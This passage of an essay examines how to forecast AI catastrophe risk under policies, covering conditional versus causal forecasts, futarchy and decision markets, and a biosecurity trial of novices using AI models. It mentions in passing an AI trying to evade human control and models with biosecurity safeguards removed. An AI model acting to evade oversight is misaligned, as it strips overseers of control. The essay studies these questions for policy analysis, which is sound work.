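Kokotajlo, who supports a slowdown, gives the most detailed account of how one might backfire. Companies would keep building data centres during a deal to slow AI development. If the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had, and AI would improve faster than if there had been no deal. Plan A therefore requires that, if the deal breaks down, governments destroy the data centres built since it began. This might work, but governments would have to carry out the most expensive part of their agreement just after they had stopped cooperating.

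Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, a high p(doom) is not an argument for restrictions. They are also among the least likely people to estimate the risk with or without restrictions, because they reject the methods used to produce such estimates.

Other critics deny that there is much risk to reduce. Semafor reports that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, have dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Someone with this view could oppose a slowdown without thinking it dangerous, because it would delay medicines, inventions and economic growth and add very little safety.

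Kokotajlo replies that the delay would sacrifice less than it seems. In his scenario the economy still roughly doubles in size every year during the slowdown, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. He also thinks that even if AI never improved beyond today's level, it would transform society over 20 years as much as the internet did. These are forecasts too, and a critic who expects much slower growth from present-day AI would think the delay sacrifices more.

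### Same ordering, different advice

Kokotajlo and the researchers at MIRI disagree about how dangerous a careful attempt to build superintelligence would be, but both think an unrestrained race is worse than a halt. So their immediate advice can overlap. Plan A lets its pause continue indefinitely if nobody learns how to align AI, which should make it more acceptable to someone who thinks today's methods would kill everyone.

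They would be more likely to disagree later. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. His plan relies on huge numbers of AI systems that do research, are about as capable as people and much faster, and are already aligned well enough to help. Someone who thinks such systems would be too dangerous to trust would want governments to stop before building them.

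An optimist and a pessimist may agree on how outcomes rank and still give opposite advice. In this invented example, both rank a successful deal best, a race today second, and a faster race after a deal collapses worst. The last column assumes a 50% chance that the deal will collapse.

| Forecaster | Race today | Deal that holds | Deal that collapses | Deal with a 50% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
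| Pessimist | 90% | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Optimist | 5% | 3% | 10% | 6.5% |

The pessimist should favour the deal, because it lowers her estimate of the risk from 90% to 62.5%. The optimist should oppose it even if it has no other drawbacks, because it raises his estimate from 5% to 6.5%. He would support the deal only if he thought its chance of collapse was below about 29%, while she would support it if she thought that chance was as high as 92%. The pessimist can accept a fragile deal because she already thinks a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe, so a failed deal can't make her prospects much worse. The optimist has more to lose from a failed deal, so he needs good evidence that a deal would last before he supports it.

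## Does the risk forecast under a policy show what the policy does?

Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if the government adopts a policy and 10% if it does not. We can't conclude from these forecasts that the policy removes four-fifths of the risk unless the futures in which the government adopts it are otherwise as dangerous as the futures in which it doesn't. Governments often pass strict safety laws because something has already gone wrong, so news that a strict AI law had passed could be a reason to think that AI had become more dangerous, even if the law helped.

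In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson compares the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it does not, and lists "decision selection bias" as a possible problem. Armies tend to send troops where fighting already looks likely, so war could be more common after troop movements even if the troops deter some attacks.

### Observing a policy and imposing one

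An ordinary conditional forecast, P(U|A), is the risk in the futures where the government adopts the policy, whatever its reasons. The causal risk is the risk if someone imposed the policy and nothing else about the starting situation differed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(U|do(A)), where "do" marks an action from outside the situation.

*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) illustrates the difference with the price of coffee. An analyst who sees that coffee costs $7 can infer something about the market conditions behind that price. She can't do so if an outside authority fixed the price at $7, and she will misjudge the consequences if she reasons as though the market had set it.

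The two branches of a conditional forecast can differ even if the policy does nothing. In a joke example from *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal*, the chance of a "many-Crocs" event is 10% if President Biden passes a "DRESS-WELL act" and 5% if he doesn't. The act could have no effect on footwear and the gap could still arise, because he might pass it only after early signs that Crocs were selling well.

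### A helpful policy that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI development is in a dangerous situation. The government adopts a safety policy in 80% of dangerous situations and in 10% of the others. The policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20% in a dangerous situation and from 3% to 2% otherwise. Out of 10,000 possible futures, we would expect:

| Situation | Policy | Futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
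|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | 2,400 | 20% | 480 |
| Dangerous | No | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Less dangerous | Yes | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| Less dangerous | No | 6,300 | 3% | 189 |

The government adopts the policy in 3,100 futures, and 494 of them end in catastrophe. It does not adopt the policy in 6,900 futures, and 369 of those end in catastrophe. The conditional forecasts are therefore

P(U|A) = 494/3,100 = 15.9%

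P(U|not A) = 369/6,900 = 5.3%

The risk is three times as high with the policy as without it, although the policy removes a third of the risk whether or not the situation is dangerous. The risk is higher with the policy because 77% of the futures with it are dangerous, compared with 9% of those without it.

To find the causal risks, we impose the same choice on all 10,000 futures, of which 3,000 are dangerous:

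P(U|do(A)) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

P(U|do(not A)) = 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 3% = 11.1%

Imposing the policy lowers the risk by 3.7 percentage points, or one third. A legislator who saw only the conditional forecasts might vote against the policy.

The policy does more good in the futures where the government would choose it. The risk in those futures would be 23.9% without the policy, and the policy lowers it by 8 points. The 3.7-point reduction is the better guide for someone who must decide now, without knowing which situation the world is in, while the 8-point reduction is more relevant to whether governments that adopt the policy are right to do so.

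### A harmful policy that looks helpful

Selection effects can also make a policy look better than it is. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, as a monument to prosperity. The statue would leave the country slightly worse off. But a country that would spend so much on a statue is probably doing well, so approval of the proposal would be evidence of a good economy.

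An AI treaty could have the same advantage. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the major governments are competent and willing to cooperate. If they are, they have a 70% chance of signing the treaty, and if not, 10%. Without the treaty, the risk of catastrophe is 3% if they are competent and cooperative and 15% otherwise. Suppose also that the treaty adds one percentage point of risk in either case, perhaps because it gives people false confidence.

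The treaty raises the causal risk from 10.2% to 11.2%, even though the conditional forecast is about half as high with the treaty (6.1%) as without it (12.8%). The conditional forecast is lower with the treaty because most of the futures with a treaty have competent governments, and those futures would have been safer anyway.

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% risk under Plan A may have some of this bias. Governments that could agree on such a demanding plan and verify compliance would probably handle AI better than today's governments, even without the plan. If his 15% is an ordinary conditional forecast, the plan itself may account for only part of the difference between that figure and the risk under current conditions.

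A simple model covers both kinds of error. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), an audit of forecasting models that answer what-if questions, uses a model in which a common cause Z affects both a control X and an outcome Y. Without its time lags, the model is

X = αZ + noise

Y = βX + γZ + noise

Here X could be the strictness of a policy, Y the level of risk, and β the policy's true effect. Anyone who compares strict policies with lax ones without allowing for Z will estimate the effect as

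β + αγ Var(Z)/Var(X)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies. If Z is danger, it makes both a strict policy and a catastrophe more likely, so α and γ are positive and the policy looks worse than it is. If Z is good government, α is positive but γ is negative, and the policy looks better. Both causes could be at work in the same forecast, so a reader cannot correct it by assuming that the error always goes in one direction.

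### Publishing a conditional forecast can change it

In the earlier example, Ruth's conditional forecasts still held after publication, but her headline probability did not. However, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers cases where the conditional forecast itself influences the choice of policy.

If there is a selection effect, this influence can make the forecast outdated. Suppose a report on the safety policy persuades governments to adopt it in 95% of dangerous situations and 60% of the others. The policy works as before, but the futures that have it are now safer on average. The conditional risk with the policy falls from 15.9% to 9.3%, while the causal risk stays at 7.4%. Ruth's branches stayed the same only because her example had no selection effect.

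### Ways to remove the selection effect

The calculation of the causal risks in the safety-policy example used what statisticians call the adjustment formula:

P(U|do(A)) = Σ P(U|A, z) P(z)

Here z is a possible situation, and Σ means that we add up the results for all of them. An ordinary conditional forecast combines the same risks with different weights:

P(U|A) = Σ P(U|A, z) P(z|A)

The adjustment formula weights dangerous situations at their original 30%, while the conditional forecast weights them at 77%, their share of the futures in which the government adopts the policy.

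A panel can apply the formula by estimating how likely each situation is and then the risk in each one, with and without the policy. The result is correct only if the situations capture every important fact that affects both the government's choice and the risk. Suppose forecasters can't tell whether the situation is dangerous, and instead use a public warning sign that appears in 70% of dangerous situations and 20% of the others. If they adjust for the sign alone, they get a risk of 14.4% with the policy and 6.0% without it. The policy still looks harmful because the government is responding to danger that the sign doesn't fully reveal.

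Adding more facts helps, but the number of forecasts grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 situations, and each needs two risk estimates. That is too many for a human panel, though a language model could attempt them.

The facts must also not be consequences of the policy. In the model from *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, setting the value of X leaves Z unchanged because Z is a cause of X, not an effect. The speed of AI progress may not meet this condition. Suppose a law limits the training of large models. If forecasters compare the risk with and without the law but assume rapid progress in both cases, they leave out the law's main benefit, which is to make rapid progress less likely.

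Another remedy is to ask for forecasts at the moment of decision, when forecasters know everything that the government knows about the danger. They then learn nothing more about the danger from the government's choice. If everyone knows that the situation is dangerous, the forecasts are 20% with the policy and 30% without it. If nobody knows whether it is dangerous, the government can't respond to the danger, and the conditional forecasts equal the causal risks of 7.4% and 11.1%.

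This remedy fails if the government has secret information, because forecasters can infer some of what it knows from its choice. AI companies don't publish all their safety tests, so a government that has seen the unpublished ones may have such information. The remedy is also hard to apply to a policy that might pass at any time in the next five years, since the government will probably learn a great deal before it decides.

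Researchers can also ask forecasters to suppose that the policy passes for a reason unrelated to AI. For example, a bill might pass by one vote because an opponent's train was late. Its passage would reveal very little about how dangerous AI is or how competent the government is. However, a law that passed by accident might have too few supporters to pay for inspectors or prevent its repeal. In that case, the forecaster would be estimating the effect of a weaker law than one that passed because a majority wanted it.

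The $500 million campaign in FRI's nuclear study could serve as an outside cause of this kind. Researchers could ask for the risk with and without the money, and any difference would be the money's effect. But for the crisis communications network, the panel's medians imply a difference of only about a tenth of a percentage point, on a baseline of 5%. Few people could reliably estimate a difference that small.

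If a lottery decided whether the policy took effect, there would be no selection effect, and α in the simple model would be zero. Dangerous situations would make up 30% of futures both with and without the policy, so ordinary conditional forecasts would again be 7.4% with it and 11.1% without it. Experiments usually need many cases for luck to average out, but forecasters would not need many lotteries, because they would know in advance that the draw was unrelated to the danger. They would still have to judge how well the policy works.

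*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a lottery of this kind for bets on whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. For example, if each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, winnings on the repeated studies are multiplied by 20. Forecasters then have a reason to treat every study as if someone will repeat it.

A government could similarly draw lots to decide which AI companies to inspect, but it is unlikely to decide whether to sign a treaty that way. Evidence from the inspections might also go out of date, because inspections that catch problems in today's models may miss them in much more capable ones. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) distinguishes a policy's effect where and when a government introduced it from its effect in another population or at a later time. Researchers would need a simulated world to return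 to the same starting point and change only the policy.

### How FRI words its policy questions

In the nuclear study, Williams and colleagues asked directly for the causal risk by telling participants to count only a policy's own effects. They also had participants assume that the policy would start immediately, which leaves less time for new dangers to prompt its adoption. Their policy descriptions set out what governments would do and by what date, but gave no outside reason for governments to act, so participants had to work out for themselves what a policy's adoption would reveal, and ignore it.

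The effect of a policy is especially difficult to isolate when the policy consists of cooperation. The communications network requires every nuclear-armed state to be an active participant by January 2030. It's hard to imagine North Korea and the United States both using the network without also imagining them on better terms. Some participants who expected a large benefit mentioned trust and transparency between states, which the network might create but governments might also need before joining. The experts' median cut of 25% could therefore include some selection effect. Their 20% for failsafe reviews is probably less affected, because each government would mainly examine its own systems.

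The study allows a partial check. The first survey asked participants how their forecasts would change if the United States had a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and most said their forecasts would not change. The second asked some participants about the causal effect of the same policy. Comparing each person's two answers would give only a rough idea of how much the instruction mattered, because the first question was about having the policy in 2030 and the second was about announcing it by January 2026.

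FRI measures relative risk against the headline probability, which also affects how effective a policy looks. In the safety-policy example, dividing the 7.4% risk under the policy by the 8.6% headline gives a relative risk of 0.86, while dividing it by the 11.1% risk without the policy gives 0.67. The policy looks much less effective against the headline because the government already had a 31% chance of adopting it. The difference would be smaller for the communications network, which the median expert thought had a 15% chance of adoption.

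*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, co-written by several FRI researchers, collected estimates of the "marginal effect" of six policies on economic growth and on the share of people in the labour force, both unconditionally and assuming rapid AI progress. Fixing the speed of progress removes an important source of selection, because rapid progress could both disrupt the economy and lead governments to intervene. Economists also estimated, on average, a 38.6% chance of slow progress, 47.4% of moderate progress and 14.0% of rapid progress. With policy forecasts for all three scenarios, researchers could use those probabilities as the weights in the adjustment formula. This would work for a policy such as retraining workers, which is unlikely to change the speed of AI progress much, but not for a limit on AI development.

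FRI's biological-risk study similarly held AI's capability fixed in its questions about safeguards. This prevents forecasters from treating the safeguards as a sign that the capability has arrived, but they could still assume another reason for adopting them, such as a small outbreak that frightened legislators. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues left experts more to assume, because its mitigation scenario doesn't explain why organisations and governments decided to make an effort. One expert might have imagined responsible companies and another a serious accident.

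A question about an AI law could combine several of these remedies, as in this example: "Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a lottery decides whether this law takes effect, and that the government would enforce it as it enforces other safety laws. What is the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if the law takes effect, and what is it if the law does not?" This wording fixes the date, provides an outside cause for the law's adoption and prevents forecasters from assuming that a law adopted by chance would be weakly enforced.

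It should also state what the government may do if the law is not chosen in the lottery. As *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* notes, forecasting the effect of an intervention requires projecting what would have happened without it. If the government could pass the same law a year later, the forecast would measure the benefit of acting a year sooner. If it could never pass a similar law, the forecast would measure the benefit of having the law at all, which is probably much larger. A legislator deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs the forecast that allows for a later law.

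## Can betting markets price the risk under each policy?

A forecasting panel can ask its members to ignore why a policy was adopted, but it can't check whether they did. A betting market relies on financial incentives instead. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 4 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 4%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit by correcting it.

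To price the risk under a policy, a market can use a called-off bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, but the bet counts only if the government adopts a certain safety law by the end of 2027. A trader buys one for 8 cents. If the government doesn't adopt the law, the market cancels the bet and returns her 8 cents. If it does, the bet stands, and she gets $1 if there is a catastrophe and nothing if there isn't. At a price of x dollars, her expected profit is

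P(A) × [P(U|A) − x]

This is zero when x equals P(U|A), however likely the government is to adopt the law. Traders will buy if they think the risk under the law is higher than the price and sell if they think it is lower, so the price should settle near their combined estimate of P(U|A). A second market prices the risk without the law by returning the stakes if the government adopts it.

Hanson shows how to get the same estimate from ordinary contracts. In his example, a market splits one dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of whether troops move and whether war follows. If a contract that pays when the troops move costs 20 cents, and one that pays when the troops move and war follows costs 3 cents, the implied chance of war if the troops move is 3/20, or 15%.

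In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed using the prices of conditional bets to advise decisions, and he soon called their use in government "futarchy". Citizens would vote on what they want, perhaps by choosing a measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on how each policy would affect that measure, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price. To avoid an AI catastrophe, it would adopt the policy under which a bet on catastrophe had the lowest price.

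### Why rational traders can give misleading prices

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that these prices don't show what a policy would do. Called-off bets carry the selection effects described in the previous section, even if every trader is rational. Dynomight imagines markets on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump does or doesn't send the American military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of fighting between American and Russian forces, but they would also take the order as a sign that Trump was in a mood to do other risky things. A trader who ignored that sign would lose money to traders who took it into account.

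Dynomight argues that futarchy still has this problem, even though a government that simply follows the prices has no private motives for traders to guess. The argument uses an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. People trade contracts on both coins for a week. Someone then flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, while the market cancels the bets on the other coin.

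Coin A is the better coin to flip, but traders who expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes will pay more for B. Their bets will pay if B always lands heads, since its price will rise, and they will get their money back if its price falls because it always lands tails. A contract on B is therefore worth almost $1 to them, rather than 59 cents. Bolton Bailey ran this market on the betting site Manifold, and B's price soon rose to 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

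When a government is looking for the lowest risk, the same effect makes an uncertain policy look too safe. Suppose one law carries a known 5% risk of catastrophe, and another carries a risk of either 1% or 11%, with equal probability, for an average of 6%. If traders expect to find out which before the government decides, they will assume that the government will adopt the second law, and bets on it will stand, only if its risk is 1%. Its contracts will therefore trade at about 1 cent from the start, making it look five times as safe as the first law. Those prices would mislead a government that had to choose that day, but one that waited for the news would do well, ending up with a 1% risk half the time and a 5% risk the other half.

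Dynomight also proves that if a market cancels bets when the final price is too low, no payout formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs. Two traders may agree on how likely the bets are to stand and on what will happen if they do, but disagree about what the policy would have done if the bets were cancelled. They expect the same return under any formula, so they will pay the same price, even though one of them thinks the policy is much more dangerous.

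### Which cases do Hanson's replies cover?

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. He proposes that the government announce the time of a decision just beforehand and let people with inside information trade, so that the final prices reflect everything the government knows.

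Dynomight conceded that the prices in Bailey's market were right by the time it closed, and proposed a harder version. In this version, the market may close on any day without warning, and it is equally likely to close before or after the truth about coin B comes out. A bet on B stands if the market closes first, which has a 50% chance, or if the truth comes out first and B always lands heads, which adds 29.5 percentage points. B has a 59% chance of landing heads overall, so traders will pay about 59/79.5, or 74 cents. If the market closes first, anyone who follows the prices will flip B, the worse coin. That lowers their chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but traders would still pay more for B than for A if B had a 45% chance of always landing heads, and then following the prices would lower it by 15 points.

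Hanson's solution is to hold a market just before each moment at which the government might decide, with "wait" as a third option. This works if the government always follows the prices. Dynomight's objection applies when a legislature hasn't committed to following them and might pass an AI law at any point in the next five years, partly because of evidence that traders haven't seen. Hanson warned in 2013 that hidden information can seriously distort prices when decision-makers use them only as advice.

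The Manifold newsletter calls the coin test an edge case, partly because nobody knows the exact odds of a political outcome. But Dynomight's argument only requires traders to expect more information to come out before the decision, as almost anyone betting on AI policy would.

A commenter on Dynomight's essay made a better defence. Suppose a hospital runs a market on cancer treatments, including amputation of the patient's left leg. Speculators can safely bet on amputation, because doctors will choose it only if tests show that it would work. This makes its price too high, but less so as amputation gets close to being the top-priced option, because buyers could then cause doctors to perform an operation that fails. On this argument, the highest-priced option may still be the best one even if the prices of unlikely options are wrong. The price for a treaty that hardly anyone expects governments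 to sign would therefore be a poor guide to what it would achieve today.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that the bias is rare. He imagines traders who know only the range of values a company's stock might take if the board keeps or dismisses its chief executive, while the board knows the exact values. He finds one pattern of uncertainty in which the price conditional on keeping the executive is higher even though dismissal is better on the traders' information, and many others in which this problem does not arise. But his board always chooses the better option, whereas the government in the earlier safety-policy example adopted a helpful policy mainly when AI was dangerous, which made the policy look harmful. His result therefore gives little reason to expect the bias to be rare for AI laws.

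He also suggests rejecting 5% of accepted proposals at random, which should do less harm than adopting bad proposals at random. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random draw, and in the safety-policy example they would. Out of 10,000 futures, the government would have adopted the policy in 3,100, and the draw would cancel 155 of those adoptions. Adding those 155 futures to the 6,900 without the policy raises the risk without it only from 5.3% to 5.8%, still far below the 15.9% with it. If a bet stood only when the draw cancelled the policy, it would put the risk without the policy at 23.9%, and the comparison would correctly show that the policy helps.

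### How a trader can gain by steering the decision

Traders may also have a reason to lie even when nobody has any secrets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market's estimate for B.

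The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, but it can score only the forecast for the developer the manager hires. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B. The expert has not improved the forecast for B, so she earns nothing. If she claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert can expect a payment for correcting the forecast for A. She is not penalized for lying about B, because nobody will find out how B would have done.

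According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can remove this temptation from a market if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any procedure that can leave an option with no chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for the same report, so the market can't give both of them a strict incentive to report honestly.

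Their solution is to give every option some chance and divide the payment by that chance. If an expert would ordinarily receive a score of s for a forecast, and the decision-maker takes the option with probability d, the expected payment is

d × (s/d) = s

The probability cancels, so the expert can't gain by changing it. An option that the government takes 1% of the time needs payments 100 times the ordinary size, and one it takes 0.1% of the time needs payments 1,000 times as large as usual. Replication Markets scaled its winnings in the same way. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

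The larger payments expose the organiser to larger losses. If the organiser of an ordinary market could lose at most $10,000, they could lose up to $1 million on the same market for an option with a 1% chance of being chosen. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that would pass this risk to a third party.

Insurance can't remove the risk of the draw itself. Suppose the worse of two AI laws has a 1% chance of winning and carries five percentage points more risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. On average, the draw would cause 400,000 additional deaths. This might be worthwhile if the market prevented a larger mistake, but a minister would find it very hard to go through with the draw. Chen and colleagues doubt that even a manager would keep a promise to hire the slower developer.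 *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the draw by having experts forecast a substitute for the final outcome. For AI catastrophe, it would be difficult to find a substitute that people can observe whichever law they adopt.

The theorem also assumes that experts have no stake in the decision beyond their market payments. An AI company that opposes a law could buy contracts on a catastrophe under that law and push up their price. If the government rejects the law as a result, the market refunds the company's money, and traders who bet against the company earn nothing. The commenter who gave the amputation example suspected, for the same reason, that a rich manipulator could get away with this. Hanson thinks manipulation is not a serious problem, but the Manifold newsletter disagrees and cites a study run on the site. A real draw with scaled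 payments would help, because the company could then expect to lose as much as it would in an ordinary market.

### Bets on a catastrophe

Nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone. A contract that pays only in that event is worthless to its owner, even if she thinks extinction is likely, and its seller will never have to pay. Its price should therefore be close to zero whatever traders believe about the risk.

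Smaller catastrophes leave survivors, but money may be less useful to them. Suppose a dollar after a catastrophe is worth k times as much to a trader as a dollar without one. If she puts the risk at p, the most she will pay for a contract is

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With k at one half, Ruth's risks of 2% with a policy and 10% without it become prices of about 1.0 and 5.3 cents. Both prices are far too low as estimates of the risk, but the second is still about five times the first. Such prices could help a government compare policies, as long as the choice of policy didn't affect what money would be worth to the survivors. As k approaches zero, both prices also approach zero, and trading costs would hide the difference between them.

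Long delays discourage trading even if money keeps its value. The Manifold newsletter asks why anyone would correct a price on a distant war when a savings account pays 4%, especially if the market may cancel the bet and return only the stake. At that rate, $1 saved in 2026 becomes $2.56 by 2050. Consider a trader who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% and earns no interest on her stake. She would buy a contract paying $1 if it happens only below about 4 cents. She would sell one only above about 65 cents, because she must set aside enough money to cover the payout. Between those prices, she would do better to leave her money in the bank.

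Paying traders interest on their stakes would close most of that gap. Traders could also sell their contracts early, but the resale price would depend on what other traders believed at the time, not on whether a catastrophe had happened. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson quotes Paul Hewitt, a critic of futarchy, who asks whether a market on national welfare over 20 years can be accurate when the government makes its decision, rather than shortly before the outcome is known. A market on AI catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 would also have to be accurate when the decision is made.

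Small probabilities are hard to price even over one year. Suppose the risk of a large epidemic within the year is 0.3%, and a contract that pays $1 if one occurs costs 1.5 cents. A seller would set aside 98.5 cents and expect to make 1.2 cents, but could earn 3.9 cents by putting the same money in savings. The price could therefore stay at five times the actual risk until the contract expired.

### Conditional questions about AI

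Prediction markets have grown quickly, but much of the money is on sport. *Mantic Monday*, an Astral Codex Ten post from January 2026, reports that monthly trading had risen from millions of dollars to billions. Sport made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, two of the main exchanges. One $686,000 market was on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week.

Futarchy has been tested on Manifold with a game as well as the coin market. The site's traders played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, choosing each move through called-off bets on whether they would win the match. Tumbles had to commit to his move before each round's betting began, and he could bet too, except in the last 12 hours. The traders won 4–3. Random moves would have given them about an even chance of winning, and according to the newsletter, the match was hardly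 a meaningful test.

McCaslin and colleagues opened ten questions about AI extinction on Metaculus, in a series that runs until July 2100. Forecasters enter probabilities, which the site scores, instead of placing bets. Each of the four conditional pairs works much like two called-off bets, because only one of the pair's conditions can come true. But the conditions are warning signs rather than policies, so even a very active series would not price the risk under a law or treaty.

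A market could more easily price an AI law's effect on smaller and earlier harms, such as an accident that causes at least a billion dollars of damage by 2030. Traders could collect within a few years, and the probabilities would be large enough to make correcting errors in them worthwhile. Isolating the law's own effect would still require a random draw or one of Hanson's other remedies. The prices would also be of limited use for judging whether a law reduces the risk of extinction, since a measure that prevents ordinary accidents may do little to stop an AI trying to evade human control.

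## How accurate are conditional forecasts?

Only one branch of a conditional forecast comes true, so we can score at most one of Ruth's two estimates, 2% with the policy and 10% without it. We can never directly score the gap between them, which is the benefit she expected from the policy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives this as the reason forecasting tests usually leave out questions about what would have happened otherwise.

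Scoring many forecasts together helps a little. If a panel forecasts the consequences of 100 laws and ten of them pass, researchers can check the ten forecasts whose conditions came true. But good scores would not prove that the panel understood the laws' effects. In the earlier example of a safety policy that governments adopt mainly when AI is dangerous, forecasts of 15.9% with the policy and 5.3% without it would be perfectly calibrated but would still make a helpful policy look harmful.

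Rare outcomes are hard to score even when the condition is met. Suppose we want to know whether the annual risk of a large epidemic is 1.5% or 0.3%. If it is really 1.5%, each year of observation adds on average

0.015 × ln(1.5/0.3) + 0.985 × ln(98.5/99.7) ≈ 0.0122

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right answer. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 245 years. A question about extinction by 2100 resolves sooner than that, but still too late to help anyone who has to decide now.

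### Checks that don't need an outcome

Researchers can check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other before any of them resolve. A bookmaker could exploit the person in the earlier example, who put the risk at 5% overall, 6% with a policy and 8% without it. By her own numbers, she should be willing to sell, for 5 cents, a contract that pays $1 after a catastrophe, and to buy two called-off contracts with the same payout. One costs 6 cents and counts only if the policy passes, and the other costs 8 cents and counts only if it doesn't. She then loses 1 cent if the policy passes and 3 cents if it doesn't, whether or not there is a catastrophe.

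A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests the coherence of AI forecasts of stock returns several years ahead, long before anyone knows the returns.

AI forecasters often fail such tests. A candidate can't win an election without winning the nomination, so the nomination must be at least as likely as the victory. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes violations of this kind as typical of language models, because users ask about each event separately and the model may consider party politics for one question and the economy for the other. The paper proposes having the model reason over the evidence for both questions together, which could make its forecasts both more consistent and more accurate. But coherence alone doesn't make a forecast accurate. Ruth and Omar, from the first example, were both coherent, yet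 they disagreed completely about whether the policy worked.

When a condition comes true, researchers can also check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Forecasters might pass this test and still be wrong about the risk.

Researchers can also score forecasters on how well they predict the answers of a separate panel of skilled forecasters. Those answers are available within weeks, so this is one way to provide incentives for truthful long-run forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) lists among its areas of work. However, this method rewards both panels for any mistake they share. In FRI's biological-risk study, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, and both groups predicted much slower progress in AI capabilities than occurred.

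There may also be no reliable expert panel to score conditional forecasts against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, notes that groups of human experts disagree so much about AI risk that even the human baseline is uncertain. Some participants wanted to use language models as simulated experts, but the report describes checking their estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge.

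### What happened when AI matched the virologists

The biological-risk study by Williams and colleagues allows a rough version of the updating check, because OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, more than five years before most participants expected any AI to do so. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Safeguards timed to when the experts expected to need them would have been late.

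The median expert had forecast that risk estimates would then rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. This is harder to check, because the closest evidence comes from a different panel. After August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. The survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly than before, including those that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people, which should if anything have raised the estimates.

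The mix of people probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference, because the experts and generalists gave similar answers in the original study. Some of the new panel may not have known about o3's score. The original experts thought this ability was years away, so they may also have pictured a world in which AI was far more powerful in every way. Instead, the ability arrived early, without those other advances. Whatever the reason, 1.5% is a poor guide to what people in the field believed after the condition came true, though it could still be the better estimate of the risk.

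### The wet-lab trial

The new panel was also asked to forecast a trial in which both branches would resolve. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from summer 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus commonly used in research.

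The table compares the share of novices who completed all three tasks with the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected beforehand. The last column divides the second number by the first.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
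| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test in virology, but they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. The virologists, who knew the work best, gave the least accurate forecasts of the success rates. FRI cautions that the groups were small and that none of the differences it tested between them was statistically significant. Still, the superforecasters' forecasts were lowest, and so closest to the results, in more than three-quarters of the simulated samples FRI drew from the data.

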